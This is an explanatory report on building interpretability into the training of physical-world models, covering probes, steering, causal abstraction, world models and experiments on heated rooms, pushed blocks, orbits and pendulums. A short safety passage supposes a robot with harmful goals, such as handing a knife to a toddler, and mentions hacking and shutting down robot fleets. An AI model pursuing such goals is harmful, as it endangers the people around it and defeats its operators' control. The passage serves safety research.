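# Building Interpretability into the Training of AI Models for the Physical World

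## What it means to build interpretability into training

An artificial neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations containing adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights automatically, usually until the network's outputs are close to a set of recorded examples. This procedure doesn't specify how the network should compute those outputs, so an engineer can have a network that predicts well without knowing what any number inside it represents. Interpretability research tries to work out what those numbers mean.

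Most interpretability research begins after training ends and is called post-hoc interpretability. In trained-in interpretability, the designer chooses the training objective, the data or the network's architecture so that certain internal numbers have known meanings when training ends. One proposal is to do this for physical-world models, which are trained models that predict or control a physical system such as a robot, a vehicle, a laboratory rig or a heated building. Engineers have often already named and measured the quantities that matter in these systems.

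Authors use these terms differently. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) uses "interpretability" for whether a person can follow how a model's structure leads from inputs to outputs, and "explainability" for whether a person can match parts of the model to existing scientific knowledge of the subject. By these definitions, Newton's law of gravity would be just as interpretable with the wrong value of the gravitational constant. This report uses "interpretability" for both, because someone who can follow the arithmetic of a heating model but can't tell which number is the room temperature has gained very little. The paper's term "intrinsic" refers to interpretability built in during training.

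### From observations to a latent state

In a room with a heater and a thermostat, sensors record the indoor temperature, the outdoor temperature, the heater's power and the sunlight every fifteen minutes. A network that forecasts the indoor temperature receives the last few hours of these readings as a list of numbers. Its first layer multiplies them by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum. The next layer does the same to the first layer's output. Partway through, the network produces a list of, say, sixty-four numbers that summarise the readings. This list is called the latent state, and the remaining layers compute the forecast from it.

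A good latent state contains more than the latest readings. For example, heat stored in the walls affects the temperature for hours, and although no sensor measures it, it can be partly inferred from past readings. Ordinary training pushes the network to keep this information but not to keep it in one place, so it may be spread across all sixty-four numbers and mixed with information about sunlight and the time of day.

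A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment will change, usually given an action. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, write the kind with a latent state as two functions:

$$z_t = h(x_{\le t},\, a_{<t}), \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = f(z_t,\, a_t).$$

The encoder $h$ maps all observations $x$ so far and all earlier actions $a$ to a latent state $z_t$. The function $f$ predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action about to be taken. In the room, the action is the heater's power. A controller can apply $f$ repeatedly to simulate several heating schedules before running one on the real heater.

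Definitions of a world model differ in breadth. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) includes any learned or partly learned model that makes these predictions, whatever its design, and treats the action as optional. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) is stricter and requires the latent state to summarise more than the current observation, change in a way that predicts the future, and reflect the consequences of actions. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) requires a useful world model to also predict how the environment changes under intervention, which is much harder than predicting which readings tend to occur together.

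Success at a task does not show that a world model meets any of these standards. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider took TD-MPC2, a system that had learned to control simulated pendulums from images, and removed the parts trained to estimate reward and choose actions. Performance fell sharply when they planned with the learned dynamics alone, because the removed parts had been making up for a poor model of the pendulums.

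### Reading a finished network, and changing it

Two tools of post-hoc interpretability matter for everything that follows. A probe is a small model trained to read a quantity out of a network's internal activity. In the linear form that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe, it computes

$$\hat y = W z + b,$$

where $z$ is the activity at some layer and $\hat y$ is the estimate of the quantity. To probe the room network for outdoor temperature, a researcher freezes the network, stores its latent state at a few thousand moments together with the thermometer reading, and fits $W$ and $b$. Good estimates at fresh moments mean that the information is present.

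Accurate probe results show only that the information is present. The later layers may never use it, and *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that many of the features to which a probe gives weight are readouts with little influence on behaviour. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) found a case where the more accurate probe was less useful for changing the model's output. They gave the language model Llama-2-7B 8,000 prompts, each the opening of a sentence about a named person's year of birth, and fitted probes to predict the year from the model's activity. A plain least-squares probe had a mean squared error of 0.07, on a scale where always guessing the average scores 1. A probe with a penalty on large weights did worse, at 0.25. To test each probe's direction, they took the model's activity for one person, replaced its component along that direction with the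 component from someone born in another decade, and checked whether the predicted decade changed to match. Swapping along the plain probe's direction gave an error of 13.7, the same as with no swap. Swapping along the penalised probe's direction reduced the error to 7.1, close to the 6.4 for a direction optimised for swapping.

The reason lies in the least-squares formula. If one splits the activity into uncorrelated directions, the probe's weight on each direction is

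$$w = \frac{c}{\sigma^2 + \kappa/n},$$

where $c$ is the covariance between activity in that direction and the target, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the activity there, $n$ is the number of examples and $\kappa$ is the penalty. With $\kappa = 0$, a direction in which the activity barely varies has a tiny denominator, so the faintest correlation with birth year earns it a large weight. The probe then leans on quiet directions that the model does not use. Emneby and colleagues scored their probes on the same prompts they had fitted them to, which flatters the plain one. But they saw the same split in a small network for which they could list every possible input up to eight symbols long, leaving no sampling noise to blame.

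Probes can also miss information that a network uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines networks that count objects in images. In the last layer, probes could read the count from the activity at the objects' positions, but swapping that activity didn't change the network's answer. In the middle layers, swaps changed the answer even though probes detected little information about the count.

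Steering is the second tool: changing a network's internal activity while it runs in order to change its output. The usual recipe adds a multiple of a fixed vector,

$$\tilde z = z + \alpha v,$$

with $\alpha$ setting the strength. One way to get $v$ is to subtract the average activity in one condition from the average in another, for instance cold hours from warm hours. If the forecast then rises as $\alpha$ rises, the direction has some causal influence on it, which is more than a probe can establish. It may still be a muddle. Warm hours are often sunny hours, and a vector built this way could push the network's record of sunlight along with its record of temperature. Barez and colleagues warn of exactly this kind of side effect, and add that a direction found on one set of data may fail on another.

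### Interventions, causal models and abstractions

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value instead of observing the value it happens to take. The difference is easy to see in the room. Suppose that the indoor temperature changes each quarter of an hour according to

$$T_{\text{next}} = T + 0.5\,u - 0.02\,(T - T_{\text{out}}),$$

where $u$ is the heater's power in kilowatts and $T_{\text{out}}$ is the outdoor temperature. An ideal thermostat set to 20 degrees supplies just enough power to cancel the loss: 0.4 kilowatts when it is 10 degrees outside, 0.8 at freezing point. Anyone who only watches sees the heater's power go up and down while the room stays at 20. A network trained on such recordings can forecast "20" for ever and never be wrong, with no use for the heater reading. Now disconnect the thermostat on a freezing day and hold the heater at 2 kilowatts. After a quarter of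 an hour the room is at 20.6 degrees, and the forecast still says 20.

The equation and the thermostat's rule together form a causal model. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a set of possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of the others. An intervention replaces one mechanism with a constant and leaves the rest unchanged. For example, holding the heater at 2 kilowatts replaces the thermostat's rule with that constant but keeps the physics of heat loss.

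That was an intervention on the physical system. An intervention on the network happens inside the computer and doesn't affect the room. For example, if one number in the latent state is meant to be the indoor temperature, a researcher can overwrite its value of 20 with 23 on the same freezing day, with the heater at 0.8 kilowatts. The equation now gives 22.94 for the next step. If the network's forecast moves to about 22.94, the variable is controllable, meaning that setting it to a value has the effect that value should have. If the forecast doesn't change, the number only tracked the temperature, and the forecast didn't depend on it. Emneby and colleagues call this property intervention faithfulness and measure it by the gap between the output after the change and the output that the new value should produce.

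An abstraction is a small set of variables and rules that stands in for a more detailed system. Temperature, for example, is a single number that summarizes the motions of some billion billion billion air molecules. Geiger and colleagues compare neural networks to the weather or an economy, where a few large-scale variables may stand in for many small ones. They ask when a simple causal model is a fair summary of a network's weights and activity. The summary is faithful if it predicts what happens when someone changes the network's internal variables. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes a common way to measure how faithful a summary is. Researchers swap matching internal values between two runs, in both the network and the summary, and count how often the network and the summary then give the same result.

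An accurate summary of what a network computes can still be wrong about the physical system it models. If a network always forecasts a room temperature of 20 degrees, "the heater makes no difference" describes the network perfectly, but it is false of the room. The heat equation does describe the room, but it doesn't explain how that network makes its forecasts. For models of the physical world, the goal of building interpretability into training is a network for which the same abstraction correctly describes both the network and the physical system. Checking this requires intervening on both.

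Some authors use these words only for the match between model and world. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call a world model faithful when its latent state preserves the full state of the environment and its predicted latent states agree with those it would infer from what actually happens next. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* calls a model controllable when its predictions respond correctly to a robot's interventions.

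The thermostat problem occurs in real buildings. In *Towards Scalable Physically Consistent Neural Networks*, Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues (2022) trained several networks on three years of recordings from a three-room apartment unit in Switzerland, heated and cooled by water in the ceiling. A standard network with memory (an LSTM) forecast temperatures over three days with an average error of 1.27 degrees, compared with 1.79 for a simple physical model. But when they switched the power input for one room from heating to off to cooling, the forecasts hardly changed, and heating sometimes gave the lower forecast. They suspect that every controller used in those years had reacted to the weather in much the same way, so the network could predict temperatures from the weather alone.

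### Where interpretability enters training

There are three places where a designer can act on this:

- The loss is the number that training drives down, and the designer can add a term to it that grows when an internal variable or its effect departs from what it should be.
- The data can include interventions on the physical system, such as days with the heater on a random schedule, so that a network which ignores the heater makes visible errors.
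- The architecture can restrict how a variable acts, for example by letting heating reach the forecast only through a term with a positive coefficient.

*A Taxonomy of Training-Time Interpretability*, a personal essay by hisku, discusses two ways to build interpretability into training, through the loss and through the architecture. Gambhir and colleagues also include data. They report the argument that a network will rarely separate the underlying factors of its data into distinct variables unless the designer builds assumptions into the loss, architecture or data. The variables are identifiable if the data and assumptions together determine them. More recordings of the same kind may not help. In *Physics-informed Modularized Neural Network for Advanced Building Control by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an LSTM matched measured temperatures, but its forecast did not change as the power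 went from 4 kilowatts of heating to 4 kilowatts of cooling. Its violations of the expected response increased with more training data.

When the designer works through the loss, the objective has the general form

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{int}}.$$

Here $L_{\text{task}}$ measures error on the task, such as forecasting temperature, and $L_{\text{int}}$ measures how far the network is from the intended interpretation. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much task error the designer will accept for a given improvement in interpretability. When $\lambda$ is zero, training is unchanged. When it is very large, the network may satisfy the interpretability term but forecast badly. At intermediate values, as hisku points out, the task term can still outweigh the interpretability term, or the network can score well on the interpretability term without becoming any easier to understand.

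Di Natale and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained a second network with a penalty whenever more heating, or warmer weather, lowered the forecast. They set $\lambda$ to 100 so that the penalty would dominate. Average error rose to 1.37 degrees, and the forecasts still barely responded to heating. The effects shrank towards zero, while the share with the wrong sign stayed the same. The form of the penalty helps explain this, because the penalty is zero when heating has no effect on the forecast. They did not try other values of $\lambda$, so the result is evidence against this penalty at this setting, but weaker evidence against loss terms in general.

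Their own proposal builds the constraint into the architecture. One part of the network learns without constraints from sunlight and the time of day. A separate part adds heating, subtracts cooling and accounts for heat exchange with the outdoors and the neighbouring rooms. Its coefficients are exponentials, which cannot be negative, so more heating always raises the forecast temperature. Gambhir and colleagues expect such constraints to reduce expressivity, the range of functions that a model can fit, and so perhaps accuracy. In this apartment, accuracy did not fall. The three versions had errors between 1.17 and 1.25 degrees, slightly lower than the unconstrained LSTM's. The design guarantees the direction of the heater's effect, but the model still had to learn the size of that effect from the same recordings, in which the heating had almost always followed the weather.

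## The argument for physical systems and the contrast with language models

Several authors have made parts of the case for training physical-world models this way, most of them while arguing for something slightly different. Put together, the argument has four premises:

1. Physical systems have known variables and laws, so there is an answer to check a network against. Peper, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Four Principles for Physically Interpretable World Models*, make this point.
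2. Experimenters can intervene on a physical system and record the result. Gupta, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *The Essential Role of Causality in Foundation World Models for Embodied AI*, stress this advantage.
3. Passive prediction does not settle the variables that decide what an action does. Thorpe, Tretiakov and colleagues (2026), in *Physically Viable World Models*, argue this at length.
4. The operator of a machine must be able to read and set those variables. Peper and colleagues argue for reading them. Thorpe and colleagues add that a planner has to ask what would happen if a variable had another value, which means setting it.

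The proposed conclusion is that designers should build the variables into the model during training and train it on interventions. Most of the support for this comes from the limits of passive prediction. If a block's mass can't be inferred from the training data, no later analysis will find it in the network. Known laws and easy experiments don't justify the conclusion on their own, because they help post-hoc interpretability just as much. For example, an engineer can weigh a block and then probe a finished network for its mass.

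### A known answer to check against

Peper and colleagues turn the idea of a known answer into a definition. They write $\mathrm{dyn}$ for the function that moves a world model's latent state $z$ one step ahead. The model is physically interpretable if some translation $v$ from latent states to physical variables satisfies

$$v(\mathrm{dyn}(z)) = \mathrm{dyn}_{\text{phys}}(v(z))$$

for every latent state, where $\mathrm{dyn}_{\text{phys}}$ is the true law of the system. Running the network and then translating must give the same answer as translating first and then applying the physics. In the earlier example of the heated room, a latent state that $v$ translates as 23 degrees must lead to one that it translates as 22.94. Nobody has an equation like this for how politeness in one sentence affects the next.

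Having the law is still not the same as having a test. Chen, Parker and Arora (2026), in *LAWFUL*, study a network trained on motion-capture and radar data. The relevant law is the Doppler formula $f = 2v/\lambda$, which gives the shift in a radar echo's frequency from the speed $v$ of the moving body and the radar's wavelength $\lambda$. Neither the shift nor the speed appears in the training data, so the network would have to work them out. Chen and colleagues list four things that existing methods could not do:

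- measure whether changes to an internal variable have lawful effects across a continuous range of values
- find the range over which the network's mechanism holds
- verify that the network respects the law's invariants and never does what the law forbids
- measure how a derived quantity, such as speed, passes through the network

Their framework deals with the range of values and the range of validity, and only lays groundwork for the rest. *Embedding Physics Priors in Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, finds the same shortage across robotics. Interpretability is a main reason for adding physics to models, but the evidence that the resulting models are interpretable is often qualitative, and the field has no standard way to measure it.

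Someone also has to choose which variables to check. Gupta and colleagues point out that real sensor readings rarely come divided into well-defined variables. A camera produces only pixels, so the choice might be that mass and friction matter for a task and the colour of the cup does not.

### What an intervention entitles one to claim

Gupta and colleagues argue that a predictive model can also be a causal one. They accept the opposite, more common view for models trained only on observations, where a hidden common cause can produce misleading correlations. But a model trained on the results of deliberate actions can learn what the actions do, and a robot can generate such results itself.

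In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) set out what each kind of evidence can support. They write about language models and use the example of refusal, where a model declines a harmful request.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Observation: some internal activity goes along with refusal | Refusal can be decoded from this layer | Whether the layer computes refusal |
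| Intervention: overwriting the activity changes how often the model refuses | Changes here affect refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether it holds for new kinds of prompt |
| Counterfactual: for one prompt where the model complied, a certain change would have made it refuse | A claim about that one run | Other prompts, unless one has a structural model |

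A structural model is a causal model of the kind described earlier. School textbooks give one for a block on a table, but nobody has one for refusal in language models, and this may be the best argument for starting with physical systems. If an engineer knows the friction and measures the block's response to one push, they can use Newton's second law to calculate its mass, and then what any other push would have done.

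Joshi and colleagues also examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence. The count depends on how readers interpret verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely. Researchers can still make this mistake with physical-world models, because pushing a block doesn't show which internal variables the network uses.

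Gupta and colleagues concede that tests on real machines are slow, costly and risky. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson (2026), in the post that launched the research organisation Convergent Robotics, add that researchers can't ethically reproduce many unsafe situations. Data will therefore tend to be scarcest for the accidents that matter most. A simulator can fill the gap, but researchers would then be checking against the simulator's answer instead of a real measurement.

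Most existing data do not record interventions in a usable form. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* notes that a video shows what happened but often not which action caused it. Some models infer a substitute for the missing action, but it may not correspond to any motor command.

### Two blocks that look the same

Two identical-looking blocks have masses of 1 kg and 2 kg, and both have a friction coefficient $\mu$ of 0.3 with the table. Someone sets each sliding at the same speed and films it coming to rest. Friction is the only horizontal force, so

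$$m a = -\mu m g, \qquad a = -\mu g = -0.3 \times 9.8 = -2.94 \text{ m/s}^2.$$

The mass cancels. The two films match frame for frame, and a thousand more films of sliding blocks would not help. Now a robot pushes each block with a force $F$ of 10 newtons:

$$a = \frac{F}{m} - \mu g.$$

Starting from rest, the light block accelerates at 7.06 m/s² and travels about 3.5 metres in the first second, while the heavy one accelerates at 2.06 m/s² and travels about 1 metre. A network that has seen only sliding cannot tell the blocks apart. If it then trains on equal numbers of pushes of each block, still without information about which one is being pushed, the prediction that minimises its average squared error is 4.56 m/s², which is wrong for both.

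Joshi and colleagues make the same point with two iron filings, only one of them magnetised. They look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference.

For *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a simulation of this kind, in which a robot finger pushes objects that look identical but differ in mass, drag and stiffness. Drag alone determines how quickly a gliding object slows, so its mass can be inferred only from how it responds to a push. They trained several world models and fitted linear probes to them, scoring the probes so that 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average.

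Their most useful result concerns stiffness, which shows up mainly in the force on the finger. A model that received touch readings as input but did not have to predict them scored −0.01. A model that had to predict touch without receiving it scored 0.43, and one that did both scored 0.50. The inputs did contain the information, since a separate network trained to estimate stiffness from the sensor readings scored 0.78. So the right data may not be enough, and what a model is trained to predict affects whether a variable becomes readable. This supports acting during training better than the two blocks do, because post-hoc probing failed here even though the sensors had recorded the necessary information.

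In *IMPULSE*, Jin and Chou (2026) had a simulated robot push a T-shaped block three times before forecasting its response to a fourth push. Blocks that looked alike differed in friction, bounciness and resistance to turning. On 512 new blocks, the three test pushes cut the error of a one-second forecast by 11.6 to 12.8 per cent. The gain is modest, partly because of the network. When the information was fed in more simply, even the true physical values cut the error by only 6.9 to 7.8 per cent.

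### Bad advice from models that predict observations

Thorpe and colleagues tested three kinds of existing model on simulated scenes, keeping the appearance or the action nearly fixed while the physics changed.

They gave GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model that takes text and images, a still picture of a ball at the top of a ramp, with a tower of blocks, one or two walls of jelly, or a cup of water below it. Given little description, the model sometimes predicted no collision. A fuller description led it to name the right effects, but it still often got the outcome wrong. In the simulator, the single jelly wall topples forward because the ball hits it below its centre of mass, but the model tended to predict that the wall would bend or slide. For the cup, the model often answered that water might spill, when in the simulator it did spill.

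They gave LTX-2, a video generator, the first frame and a written description of each of two such scenes. Its videos looked coherent, but the ball's contact with the cup or the jelly did not produce the right motion.

The clearest case of infeasible advice came from a version of V-JEPA 2, Meta's video model, that predicts how a robot's actions will change the latent state. A planner used it to choose movements for a robot arm pushing a free-standing wall, selecting those whose predicted latent state was closest to the goal. Thorpe and colleagues then ran the chosen movements in a physics simulator. When they changed the wall's material to concrete, the plan did not adapt reliably. The planner's objective did not account for whether the arm could supply the required force.

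These examples are illustrations, described in words and pictures without success rates. They also don't all bear on the same premise. LTX-2's failures look like ordinary bad modelling, because predicting that a ball can't pass its momentum to a cup without proper contact doesn't require information about any hidden variable. Some of GPT-5.5's hedging was reasonable. The two jelly walls stay upright and slide because the table has low friction, which a picture doesn't show. The answer "it depends" identifies the problem that the test was meant to expose, and Thorpe and colleagues themselves want models to give conditional answers when the evidence leaves the outcome open.

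They also warn that a model of this kind could certify an unsafe action, such as driving a truck across a flooded road. An aerial reconstruction shows the road's shape but not the water's drag or the tyres' grip. After adding simulated water, they found that the truck could not cross safely. This demonstrated their own method but did not test the three models.

Passive data can contain more information than the two-block example suggests. Ordinary video shows many people pushing things and many objects colliding, and heavy objects often look heavy. *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners* (2026) reports that a model trained on everyday video made predictions that were sensitive to apparent mass. The test was small, came from one training run and had no numerical score, but it is still a reason to doubt the strong form of the premise. Thorpe and colleagues don't hold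 that strong form, since they accept that rich interventions, full measurements or strong prior knowledge can determine the physics.

Their remedy also differs from trained-in interpretability. They would assemble a new model for each question from simulators, estimators and learned parts. In one demonstration, a simulated robot pours an unknown liquid in a fixed way. The system then tries different viscosities in simulation until the filling, spilling and leftover liquid match the first pour, and uses the best value to plan a second pour that delivers half a glass. The system can read and set the viscosity, but this number is part of the simulator rather than a network's latent state.

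### Why an operator would need the variables

Peper and colleagues argue that unless a world model's latent state is linked to physical quantities, engineers can't use the model in standard planning and control methods or prove that a machine will stay within safe limits. The link also lets them debug the model against real physics.

Their definition describes a model that predicts the next observation from the current one, but it also has to include the actions that the machine will take. The two blocks show why. If they only slide, position, velocity and friction are enough to predict everything, so a network could satisfy the definition perfectly without representing mass. That network would not correctly predict how each block responds to a push.

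Being able to read a variable also doesn't guarantee control over its effects. Tan and colleagues trained one model with extra targets that made mass, drag and stiffness easier for a probe to read, but the model's forecasts hardly reflected these properties. The predicted effect of a push varied with mass only a quarter as much as in the simulator. On free glides, the model forecast that objects with more drag would travel further, even though the probe could read drag almost perfectly on those same glides.

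The harder objection is that a machine can work well without readable variables. Jin and Chou summarised their three test pushes in eight numbers with physical meanings, such as the expected speed after a standard push. When they fed in the raw measurements instead, the forecasts improved by a similar amount. Readable variables sacrificed little accuracy there but did not improve it, so the case for them has to rest on what a person can do with them.

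The two organisations that have made safety arguments about such machines say the stakes are high because physical actions are hard to undo. The Physical AI Safety Institute's *The Case for Physical AI Safety* (2026) is about robot foundation models, large general-purpose networks that turn a plain instruction such as "tidy the kitchen" into movements. A language model trying to cause physical harm would usually have to persuade a person to act for it, while a capable robot could act directly. Alt and colleagues add that operators may have to visit warehouses, hospitals and homes to shut down a fleet of robots.

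Both call for better ways to see inside these models, but neither argues specifically for building physical variables into them during training. Many of the dangers they describe, such as hacking, misuse and harmful goals, have little to do with errors in physical quantities such as a friction coefficient.

### Words and instruments

The two organisations differ in emphasis on how well tools built for language models will transfer to physical systems. The Physical AI Safety Institute expects many to transfer, and cites early work on steering robot models. But it says some methods may not work on the parts of a robot model that generate movements by diffusion (refining random noise step by step), and that public robot datasets may be too small and narrow for others. Alt and colleagues expect to need a new generation of tools, because most existing ones rely on inputs and outputs being language.

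Language is a real advantage for an interpreter. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces a method that turns a model's internal activity into a ranked list of words:

$$\text{lens}(h) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J h)\big).$$

$h$ is the activity at some layer. The matrix $J$ estimates how a small change in $h$ affects the final layer, at the current position and later in the text, averaged over a thousand prompts. $W_U$ is the model's own table for converting final activity into a score for every word or part of a word it can produce. Norm rescales the activity, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The words or parts of words with the highest probabilities are the ones the activity makes the model more likely to write.

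When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, the internal direction for the word "Soccer" ranked high just before the model answered. They swapped it with the direction for "Rugby", and the answer became "Rugby". In a wider test, they split each concept's internal pattern into a part made of these word directions and a remainder. The word part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the pattern's variance. Swapping it put the new answer among the model's top five in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the remainder.

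A latent world model such as V-JEPA 2 predicts another list of numbers and has no such table at its end. The Anthropic researchers suggest that words may be privileged inside a language model because producing words is the only way it can act, and they expect systems with other outputs to differ. One could in principle apply the same method to a robot's motor commands, but a reader would learn much less from a ranked list of joint torques than from "Soccer".

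The vocabulary has limits even in language models. The word directions account for at most a tenth of the variance in the model's activity, and the basic method misses concepts with no single-word name. A more serious limit is that the vocabulary provides labels rather than measurements. For a block, the word "heavy" would not separate 1 kg from 2 kg, but a kitchen scale would. Some things inside a language model have exact answers, such as a year of birth or the number of characters in a line, but honesty and politeness don't. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey, describes studies in which human annotators supply the correct meaning of an internal feature because no instrument can.

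### Contact, soft materials, people and goals

The premises hold best for rigid objects that move freely, and most useful robot work involves touching things. Contact has laws, but small errors in their inputs can change the outcome completely. Suppose a robot pushes a free-standing wall of thickness $w$ at height $h$, with friction coefficient $\mu$ at the floor. The wall slides once the force exceeds $\mu m g$, and it tips once the force times $h$ exceeds $m g w / 2$. It therefore tips before it slides if

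$$h > \frac{w}{2\mu}.$$

For a wall 20 centimetres thick, the critical height is 20 centimetres when the friction coefficient $\mu$ is 0.5 and 25 centimetres when $\mu$ is 0.4. A push at 22 centimetres therefore topples the wall at the higher friction and slides it at the lower. An operator could read the friction coefficient from the model's latent state to within a fifth of its true value and still wrongly predict whether the wall will topple or slide. Knowing the mass would not help, since it cancels again.

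With soft materials and liquids, engineers also have to choose a simplified description before there is anything to check. A handful of numbers can describe a rigid block, but a jelly wall can bend differently at every point. The video models tested in *WorldBench* (2026), a benchmark that isolates single physical concepts, estimated physical parameters poorly and generally failed to simulate materials far from the average, such as honey.

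A robot can measure a person's position and speed, but no equation gives a child's next move. Alt and colleagues use a kitchen with a child in it as their example of a place where nobody can yet write down which states are safe. A designer can tie an internal variable to the distance between the child and the robot's arm, but there is no comparable measurement of what the child is about to reach for.

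Goals are even further from physics. Alt and colleagues imagine a robot handing a knife to a toddler. The robot's world model could have every mass, force and position right, and predict the knife's path exactly. But an engineer couldn't use physical laws to work out why the robot did it, and would face the same difficulty as someone trying to work out whether a language model is honest.

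## Models that predict motion accurately without using the physical law

Experiments on planets, pendulums, radar and pushed objects suggest that a network trained to predict accurately sometimes learns the right internal variables, such as mass or speed, depending on what it has to predict. They also suggest that accuracy alone is a poor guide to whether the network has learned them. This gives designers a reason to build the variables in, rather than train for accuracy and look for them afterwards.

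### A network trained on orbits

Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions from the shape of their orbits, which are ellipses with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force that also applies to much else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts as well as Kepler also learns Newton's law.

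A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, was trained on ten million simulated solar systems. It received the positions of the sun and planets at regular intervals and had to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average. Its squared error for the next position was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the last position.

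To see what the network had absorbed, they retrained copies of it on small new tasks. A network organised around masses, distances and velocities should need only a few examples to learn a quantity that depends on them in a simple way, such as gravitational force:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}.$$

The researchers gave one copy of the model the true force at 1 per cent of the points on the orbits of our own solar system, and it predicted the force at the other points badly. A simple method that also received the true masses, positions and velocities did well with the same examples. It estimated each force from the two most similar points in those examples.

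They then retrained the network on force magnitudes from about 10,000 solar systems and looked for the law behind its predictions with symbolic regression, an automatic search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. The search gave a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, and three of the five did not contain the distance. The same search on the simple method's predictions returned Newton's law every time. The network's predictions therefore followed no consistent law, although the nested cosines probably aren't what it computes, because a formula search always returns something.

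One objection to this test is that the planets' positions don't reveal their masses, which the force formula requires. The simulated planets are so much lighter than their suns that their own mass cancels out of their motion, as it did for the sliding blocks. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by including two known forces from each test system in the retraining data. Two other results are less open to this objection. In the test on our own solar system, they rescaled each planet's forces so that the largest had length 1, which removes the mass. They also trained a second network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motion does reveal both masses. The formula search still gave an incorrect law, $F \propto m_1/e^{r}$.

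Their work on the board game Othello suggests an explanation. They took networks that had learned to predict legal moves and retrained them to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed board was often wrong, but it frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The networks had learned only as much about the board as they needed to predict legal moves.

### The same problem with a shorter memory

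*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own list of initially random numbers. Nothing in the input marked bin 3,000 as a neighbour of bin 3,001. After training, a linear probe could recover the coordinate from these lists with an R² of only 0.86. A network without accurate distances can't compute $1/r^2$.

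Liu and colleagues instead used ordinary continuous coordinates on a simpler set of orbits, with one planet and a fixed sun. They also added noise to the past positions during training to help the network tolerate its own small errors. The network then predicted well but still did not learn Newton's law. When it could use 100 past positions, probes recovered the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). When it could use only two, R² was about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse.

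The reason is visible in the equation of motion. For a short time step $\Delta t$,

$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} + \Delta t^2\,\vec a_t,
\qquad \vec a_t = -GM\,\frac{\vec r_t}{|\vec r_t|^3}.$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the pull of gravity. A network given only two positions can't fit an ellipse to a long stretch of orbit, so it has to compute the gravity term.

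Limiting the network to two input positions is a partial remedy that needs no force term in the loss, but networks with longer memories predicted better. The probe result is also weaker evidence than it seems that the network computes a force. By the same equation, the acceleration is a fixed linear combination of the two inputs and the correct output, so a linear probe could find it in almost any accurate two-position network that still carries its inputs, whether or not the network computes a force. Liu and colleagues did not test whether changing the force inside the network changes the predicted orbit accordingly.

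### Swapping the energy inside a network

Liao and Cao (2026), in *The Objective Decides*, did make changes of this kind, using conserved quantities such as energy. A frictionless pendulum with angle $\theta$ and angular speed $\omega$ has the energy (for unit mass and length)

$$H = \tfrac12\omega^2 - g\cos\theta,$$

which stays constant as it swings. They trained a small network to predict the pendulum's next angle and speed from the current ones, and a linear probe then read the energy from its hidden layer with an R² of 1.00. To test whether the prediction depended on it, they swapped the network's activity $h$ between two states of the pendulum, $s$ and $s'$, along the probe's direction $u$, as Emneby and colleagues had done for birth years:

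$$\tilde h = h(s) + u\,\big(u\cdot h(s') - u\cdot h(s)\big).$$

They ran the rest of the network on $\tilde h$ and recorded how much the prediction changed. They then calculated $\tau$, the correlation between this change and the difference in energy, over many pairs of states. $\tau$ was −0.01, no different from its value when swapping along a random direction.

Next they left the network unchanged and trained a small extra output on the same hidden layer to predict the highest point of the swing, which depends only on the energy. The same swaps now gave a $\tau$ of 0.97. They repeated the comparison on other systems, including Poseidon-B, a 158-million-parameter model that other researchers had trained to simulate fluids.

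| System | Quantity | Probe R² | $\tau$, next state | $\tau$, extra output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Energy | 1.00 | −0.01 | 0.97 |
| Electrical circuit | Energy | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| Body moving around a fixed centre | Angular momentum | 0.99 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Wave on a 32-point grid | Energy | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Kepler orbit | Energy | 0.80 | −0.02 | 0.39 |
| Fluid flow (Poseidon-B) | Kinetic energy | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.85 |

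Liao and Cao conclude that the training objective determines whether a model uses a quantity. Most of the table supports this only weakly, because the main network's objective never changed. They trained the extra output to compute energy, or something equivalent, from the hidden layer, so we would expect changing the energy there to affect that output.

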